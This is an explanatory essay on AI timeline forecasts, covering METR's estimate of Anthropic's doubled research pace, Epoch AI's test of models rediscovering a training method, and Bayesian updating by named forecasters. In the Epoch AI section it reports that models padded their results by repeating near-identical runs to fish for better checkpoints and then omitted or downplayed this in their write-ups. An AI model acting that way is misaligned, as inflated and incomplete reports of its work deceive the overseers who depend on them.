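A claim that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast therefore implies that present systems are very useful. Greenblatt wrote in spring 2026 that he thought a fourfold labour speed-up at Anthropic very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

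### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR kept a small team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

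METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. For the part of its evidence that it could publish, it used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
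| METR's overall judgement, well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval reflects only the noise in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumptions, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. So the published index figures alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. According to METR, the figure with all developers is lower possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

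Anthropic's earlier progress was also fairly slow, which makes the later rise look larger. But the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, with the old pace before and after it. The models released internally to staff since then do not fit that pattern.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

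The cause of a doubling in research pace matters for a forecast, even though the measured pace is the same either way. If better AI caused it, further improvements in AI should raise the pace again, unless the research gets harder too quickly. If new staff caused it, the pace will rise again only if Anthropic keeps hiring at an unusual rate.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra points out that this is close to her estimate of 10. But the staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A survey by METR (2026) also suggests that such answers are too high. People reported that AI tools had made them a median of 3 times faster but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. If the same discount applied to the poll, 12 would become 6 to 8, which is still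 a very large speed-up. However, both survey figures are also people's own estimates.

The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely, so the redacted evidence presumably supports them, but outsiders can't tell how strongly. METR's team was not unanimous. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

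Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, that the company thought this more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) endorses the company's view that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

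### The work that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate.

If this 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, labour would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times faster, and by Greenblatt's formula progress would go about 1.2 times faster. For progress to go 1.7 times faster, AI would have to save over 60% of the staff's time. So if AI has raised the pace 1.7-fold, most of the benefit must come from work that people still lead.

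Leading a task is also different from making an important discovery. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its earlier models could not automate research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence for this because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Ratings by models avoid some of these problems, but AI agents often overrate AI work.

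### From METR's assessment to 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Going 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same number. They say this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

Their main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher. An AI company reaches it when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, previously gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. The whole group now thinks it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before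 2028.

They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main input or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | How good AI is now at choosing experiments, and how fast it is improving |
| Extend staff reports of labour speed-up | Mid-2028 | Staff opinions of how much AI helps |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Ratings of how much of the work AI does |
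| Extend the research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 | How much AI helped a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | Better software alone can keep accelerating progress |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to match METR | February 2027 | AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold now |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears because the methods share much of their data. Three of the methods depend on how much AI currently helps researchers, or on ratings of how much work it does. The restricted model depends directly on METR's estimate, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. If METR were wrong about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, several of these dates would be too early.

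The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures with different inputs. To get the February 2027 date, the group kept only the futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly than in most of the futures they had kept.

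They don't yet know why their model was so far off. They published quickly and warn that there may be errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

Evidence about present output bears most directly on research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. In the median simulated future behind the February date, AI's taste matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the criticisms of agents' research judgement made by Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers and by OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

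Someone who thinks AI's taste is still well below a median researcher's should therefore put less trust in the February date. The evidence against that date isn't decisive, because Anthropic's unreleased models may have better judgement than the models in these tests.

### An attempt to rediscover a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could complete a research project alone. Epoch chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and no internet access.

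On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its repeats in its write-up at all. A person would have had to check everything, which lowers s in the speed-up formula even when the underlying work is good.

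The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so Epoch AI could test whether they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial copy of the human one, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to build the human method and stopped after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

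This is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably replace a research team. It is weaker evidence that they were worse than an ordinary researcher, because Epoch AI compared their results with a successful human invention. Most ideas that people try fail, and many human researchers given the same task and budget would also have fallen well short. The test covers only one invention. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

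### Whether judgement is the bottleneck

AI helps most with tasks that somebody has already specified, such as running a planned experiment. If the slow part of research is deciding what to try, speeding up the other parts may achieve little. As Brinsa puts it, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

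Bottlenecks are a good reason not to read a 12-fold personal speed-up as 12-fold progress, but they are a poor objection to METR's estimate, which measures results. In METR's main analysis, the index rose about 1.9 times as fast even with any experiments at Anthropic that waited for chips or led nowhere, so that figure already includes the effect of bottlenecks.

But Naam's critique of benchmarks applies to the index too. Models could be improving twice as fast as before on the index's well-specified tasks, while their ability to choose research goals improves at the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts that METR's central finding is significant but thinks it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work.

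Anthropic replies that Claude could speed up research without developing good judgement. According to The Decoder, the company argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude handles well. If people need to do only a few per cent of the work, each of them can get far more done.

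That reply is plausible for the next few improvements to existing methods. Incremental work would produce a superhuman AI researcher only if it eventually gave AI the missing judgement, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can do that.

### How both findings could be true

METR studied people working with AI, while Epoch AI studied AI working alone. If researchers spend 20% of their time choosing ideas and interpreting results, and AI makes the other 80% go ten times faster, their labour goes 3.6 times faster overall. By Greenblatt's formula, this doubles the pace of progress, which METR thinks has happened at Anthropic. But an agent without people to choose ideas and interpret results would produce poor research, as happened in Epoch AI's test.

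The same example shows how much a forecast for 2027 depends on the remaining human work. With the number of chips unchanged, the limits are:

| Work that only people can do | Most that labour can speed up | Most that progress can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 5.2 times |
| None | No limit from human work | Depends on chips and on how hard the research gets |

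If AI never learns to do the 20% that humans still do, the present doubling is already close to the limit, but if the human share falls to 5%, progress could more than double again. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, among other material.

Epoch AI could test this explanation by giving the same research problem and budget to agents alone, people alone, and people with agents. If people with agents did far better than either other group, METR's and Epoch AI's findings would be consistent. If they did no better than people alone, Anthropic's acceleration would need another explanation, such as hiring, or training aimed at benchmarks.

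Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat the test. Repeating it with newly published inventions would show whether the human share is shrinking. A rise from 15% to nearly 100% on methods the models have never seen would make a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 much more plausible. If scores stayed near 15% while Anthropic's index kept rising at twice its old pace, that would suggest AI was becoming a better assistant without getting much closer to replacing researchers.

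## How much a new result should change a forecast

Suppose Epoch AI repeats its test next year with a newly published invention, and the agents fail again. People who expect transformative AI late will cite the failure as evidence, and people who expect it soon will reply that they expected the agents to fail. Both groups could be reasoning correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much each group should change its forecast.

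### Bayes' rule with numbers

Take a forecaster who sees a 40% chance that AI will transform the economy early, meaning within ten years, and a 60% chance that it will do so late or never. She thinks the agents will fail the test with probability 0.7 if transformation is coming early and 0.9 if it isn't. In 1,000 imagined worlds that match her beliefs, the results are:

| | Agents fail | Agents succeed | Total |
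|---|---|---|---|
| Early transformation | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Late or never | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

If the agents fail, she is in one of 820 worlds, of which 280 have an early transformation, so her forecast should fall from 40% to 34%. If they succeed, it should rise to 67%, because 120 of the 180 remaining worlds have an early transformation. The same calculation in odds is

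new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if transformation is early divided by its probability if transformation is late. Her old odds of early transformation are 2 to 3. A failure multiplies them by 7/9, and a success multiplies them by 3.

Before the test, she has an 82% chance of ending at 34% and an 18% chance of ending at 67%. The weighted average is 40%, her starting forecast, because the two groups of worlds together make up the 1,000 she started with. Her forecast will probably fall slightly, but the average change she should expect is zero. If she were sure that next year's results would lower her forecast, she should lower it today.

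A sceptic who counts every failure as support but dismisses every success as a trick breaks this rule. A forecaster who keeps underestimating progress also breaks it by waiting for the next surprise before correcting. Todd found that most groups had been too cautious over the past 18 months. Forecasters in those groups should already have adjusted for that, unless they have reason to think the pattern has ended.

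### Flaws that everyone expected

Now suppose an agent pads its code with pointless checks, and the forecaster thought this 95% likely if transformation is early and 97% likely if it is late. Seeing it lowers her probability of early transformation from 40% to 39.5%. How ugly or embarrassing the code is doesn't enter the calculation. A flaw may be an excellent reason not to use the code, but it is weak evidence about dates if people expected it whether transformation is early or late.

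A single test can show an AI system doing some tasks well and others badly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of. The AI hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them and made up a floor plan for a seating application. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

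Most new cafés run by people also close within a few years, and hardly anyone expected an AI to make money from one in 2026. The AI's loss is therefore weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive late. A profit would be much stronger evidence that it will arrive early, and Wiblin says in advance that a profit would change his mind considerably.

Many weak results can add up if they are independent. Ten independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 7/9, would lower the forecaster's probability from 40% to about 5%. But ten complaints about the same weakness in the same model are closer to one result, as are ten enthusiastic posts about a single release.

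### Gradual and sudden progress

The likelihood ratio depends on how a person thinks progress happens. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to change the world gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains his reasoning that if someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive but still useful one last year. Even the industrial revolution looks like a smooth curve on a chart of British output.

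Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* gives the same reply to several arguments for a sudden jump. For example, he thinks cruder AI will already have been improving itself slowly before the point at which some people expect self-improvement to cause a leap. Gradual change needn't mean a late date, because if AI has large effects before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, those effects have to start earlier. Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 debate about one of Christiano's essays includes the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress".

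Someone who believes in sudden jumps expects much less warning. Suppose two forecasters both start at 40% for an early transformation and ask whether AI companies will have large revenues by now. The probabilities below are invented:

| Theory | Large revenue likely if early | Large revenue likely if late | Forecast after large revenue | Forecast after small revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 12% |
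| Sudden | 0.55 | 0.5 | 42% | 38% |

Someone who expects AI to improve gradually will revise their forecast a lot after a new result, whether it is strong or weak, while someone who expects sudden jumps will barely revise theirs. The same is true of evidence about whether AI agents are useful at work, so the two may disagree about how much poor output should change a forecast even when they agree on how poor it is.

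The best-known case for expecting little warning is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, noticed that researchers who put AGI decades away usually said that they didn't know how to build it, that their current tools were painfully hard to use, and that the systems they worked with seemed stupid. He argued that all three would be just as true two years before AGI as fifty years before it. In the terms above, these reasons have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

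Yudkowsky gives examples from other technologies. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the estimates were so wrong, and a fair count would include all the technologies that looked distant and turned out to be. He accepts that people also said "decades" when a technology really was decades away. His argument therefore removes a reason to expect AGI late without showing that it will come soon.

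How a system succeeds can matter more to a forecast than the fact that it succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess without general methods. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go in 2016, used more general techniques, so even he took it as a sign that existing methods would go further than he had expected.

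According to Wiblin, Christiano wrote in March 2026 that strong quantitative signs against transformative AI arriving soon had disappeared, and that people were now "flying blind". He thought its arrival in one to four years was consistent with existing trends. Under his theory of gradual progress, the weakness and small revenue of earlier AI had been good evidence against such an early arrival, but that evidence went away as AI became more useful.

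### Stating the change in advance

Forecasters can avoid distorting the ratio afterwards by writing it down before they see the result. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

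Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so he was treating a gold as twice as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 as if it would not. The rule about averages implies that without a gold, he should have lowered his forecast from 25% to 23.7%, a change too small for most people to notice.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad, under the contestants' time limits and without tools (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). OpenAI said that it hadn't used a narrow method built for the task, which makes the result more like AlphaGo than Deep Blue. A prediction market on the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano agreed with the resolution.

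Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight. One commenter thought this change was far too large because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano accepted that a smaller change would be reasonable. The bet mostly tested their hunches about olympiad problems, and those hunches are only loosely connected to whether AI progress is gradual.

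### Greenblatt after GPT-5

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why. In January he had thought models might well reach a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

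Yet progress had been faster than usual. He estimated METR's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. His forecast fell anyway because he had thought there was a real chance of much faster progress.

In odds, his cut means he treated the year's results as almost twice as likely if full automation would come after the start of 2029 than if it would come before. One way to judge whether that was proportionate is to work out how far he should have raised his forecast if models had made the leap. If he had given the leap a 20% chance, he should have been ready to go from 25% to 65%. If he had given it a 50% chance, he should have been ready to go to 35%. Either increase would have been a sensible reaction to an 8-hour horizon in August 2025, so the cut seems about right.

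He also worked through the steps that automation by 2029 would require. He gave only about a 25% chance that models would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks they can manage to double every 96 days. He expected it to take more than another year for AI to automate research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months after that to automate all AI research. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 much less, from 50% to 45%. One year without a leap matters less for a distant date, and he thought the steady growth was some reason to expect fast progress to continue.

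In the comments on the Redwood Research essay, a reader asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to a single model, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have wanted to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied that most of the change in his forecast came from evidence from the rest of the year, and that GPT-5 prompted him to write it up.

His forecast was too low. He expected a doubling about every 170 days for two years. Starting from GPT-5's level, that gives about 15 hours by November 2026, compared with METR's figure of up to 27 hours on harder tasks. In 2026 he raised his probability for the end of 2028 to a little under 30%, slightly above where he had started. According to Redwood Research, he called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". This suggests that further thought alone might shift them.

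Probabilities should move when evidence arrives, so a forecast can fall and then rise again without the forecaster overreacting. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, the squares of all the changes in a probability that starts at p add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For a starting probability of 25%, that is about 0.19. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes add up to about 0.03, a sixth of that, so the changes weren't suspiciously large. This is a weak test of one person, but someone who swung between 10% and 60% with every release would fail it.

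### Cotra's correction

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and its faster recent one. In March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that agents' horizon on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The new measurement justified only a small change in her estimate of the present level. If horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown from Opus 4.5's little over 5 hours to about 8 hours by February. Suppose she had expected 8 hours, with a typical error of about 40%. METR's estimate of 12 hours is much less certain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Weighting each figure by its precision gives a best guess of about 9 hours.

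The rate mattered more. From early February to the end of December, the two trends that METR had published in January for recent models give:

| Horizon in February | Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 51 hours | 117 hours |
| 12 hours | 68 hours | 156 hours |

A guess above 100 hours therefore required the faster trend under either estimate of the present level. In January she had hedged between fast and slow growth. One noisy measurement was a reason to lean towards fast growth, but not to stop allowing for slow growth.

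She also had evidence that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, but METR's 12-hour estimate already used those results, so counting them again would give them too much weight. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. These projects were new information, though she noted that such work is unusually well specified.

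METR's November figure of 27 hours is far below her March guess, though it comes from different tasks. She was probably right to raise her forecast in March, but a figure between 50 and 70 hours would have been easier to justify.

### Kokotajlo's lower requirement

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list several reasons for the change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. One is that Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of human work, and he lowered this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

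Opus 4.6's horizon had already raised the estimate of the present level, and the model had helped persuade Kokotajlo to shorten the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If "impressive" only meant that the model did well on long tasks, also lowering the requirement would count that success a third time.

A better reason would be that the model was more useful than its measured horizon implied. Cotra suggests that agents capable of 80-hour jobs might complete a year-long software project by dividing the work among themselves and keeping careful records, since such a project is usually many shorter jobs. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months. But the possibility is a reason to think AI could replace engineers before its horizon reaches three years. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say whether this was Kokotajlo's reason.

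The cut also had less effect than its size suggests. Assume that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 3 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, and that growth continues at a constant rate:

| Requirement | Doubling time | Months to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 5.5 months | 60 |
| Three years | 4 months | 44 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 4 months | 38 |

Kokotajlo's model gives earlier dates because it allows progress to speed up. But in this simple version, the new doubling time brings the date forward by 16 months and the lower requirement by only about 6. Lifland's revision also suggests that the doubling time matters more. He moved his median by a similar amount, from early 2032 to the middle of 2030, and the listed reasons don't include a cut to his requirement.

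Another reason on the list was that some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the rule about averages to justify counting this as evidence. If nobody at the companies had thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it, so the fact that some do must be at least slight evidence for it. They give this evidence little weight because many other researchers expect a later date.

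The group's next forecast, in mid-2026, included a model that doesn't need a required horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and assumed that the gain above normal speed would double every five months. Programmers would then be three times as fast after five months and five times as fast after ten. The model is a useful check on the April forecast, although the evidence he used for the present speed-up ranged from 1.04 to 4 times. By November the group had moved its dates earlier again, mainly because of METR's work at Anthropic.

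### From "slop" to an "alien tool"

Karpathy's opinion of agents changed much faster than any of these forecasts. He called them "slop" in October 2025, just after writing nanochat, a minimal version of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025) relays Karpathy's complaint that the models didn't understand his unusual design and kept trying to replace his own version of a component with the standard one.

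Mowshowitz suspects that Karpathy's standards are very high and his problems unusually hard for a model. Failure on such code was likely whether transformative AI was near or far, so it should have moved a forecast very little. Karpathy based his date for AGI on his 15 years of experience with predictions rather than on this failure. He said he averaged that experience out, and it felt like a decade. He also called the models "amazing" and the remaining problems "surmountable", as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*.

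Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the agents to a "powerful alien tool". He had reversed his view of how useful agents are. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, but the passage he quotes is about programming and gives no new date for AGI.

Karpathy had good reason to change his mind about the tools. Wiblin names Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the key breakthrough and says that tens of thousands of programmers had the same experience that December. He explains that mistakes at each step had become rare enough that delegating a well-specified task saved time. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no comparable jump. By Wiblin's reading, it had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than it had before, so steady improvement had reached a level that mattered to people at work.

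GPT-5 had produced the opposite reaction a few months earlier. Wiblin says it was exactly on the existing trend, but the public thought it was a massive flop. Someone who had followed the trend had little reason to change her forecast much after either release.

People also take cues from each other. Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors beside them pretended not to care. Enthusiasm and skepticism about AI may spread in a similar way. If so, thousands of programmers who try the same model and read each other's posts provide much less evidence than thousands of independent judgments would.

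Personal experience with AI systems can reveal things that tests miss, such as whether checking an agent's work takes longer than doing the work without the agent. It is better evidence of what AI can do now than of how fast it is improving, unless the person has given similar jobs to several generations of models.

### Wiblin's list

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had been caught out himself. Early in 2026 he published an explanation of why people's timelines were getting longer, just as opinion turned. In July he went through the year's evidence again and compared each item with what he had expected:

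| Evidence | Effect on his date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Useful agents arrived about a year before he would have guessed | Earlier |
| AI revenue grew faster than he expected | Earlier |
| Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research | Earlier |
| Claude Mythos Preview put progress about three months ahead of schedule | Earlier |
| Longer reasoning cost less than he had thought | Earlier |
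| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Unclear |
| Time horizons kept doubling every four months | None, because he expected it |
| Agents were still bad at messy real-world tasks | Later |

Overall, he moved his date about one year earlier. That is a modest change when five items supported an earlier date and one supported a later date, but the five overlap. Companies pay more for AI because the agents are useful, and Anthropic's researchers say useful agents also speed up their work.

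The geometry result barely changed his forecast because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics and didn't know how many problems OpenAI had tried. Patel had expected less of AI in mathematics, and its later results there shifted his forecast by years. Two people can react this differently to similar news without either making a mistake.

Wiblin left open whether Mythos marked a lasting acceleration in AI progress. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Mythos had brought six months of progress in three, but progress seemed to return to its old pace over the next two months. He thought the jump came from training a much larger model, but warned that two data points were too few to be sure. METR's later evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a lasting acceleration, so he was right to be cautious.

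He had made a bigger mistake in January about the cost of reasoning. Models had started writing out far more reasoning, and he had concluded that AI was on course to cost more than human labour. A later analysis by Redwood Research found that when AI succeeded at METR's tasks, it cost only about 3% as much as a person. The models were writing more mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. He had the facts right, but he hadn't asked how likely he would be to see them if AI was staying cheap.

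Wiblin still saw a real chance that fully automated AI research would take until the mid-2030s, largely because nobody could tell whether AI was improving as fast at messy work as at clean work. A new test called AA-Briefcase may help answer that. It gives models a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model on the test in July, completed everything in a task about 3% of the time. Almost everyone would have expected a low first score, so this result should hardly change a forecast. A score of 60% a year later should greatly change the forecast of anyone who thinks AI will improve slowly at messy work.
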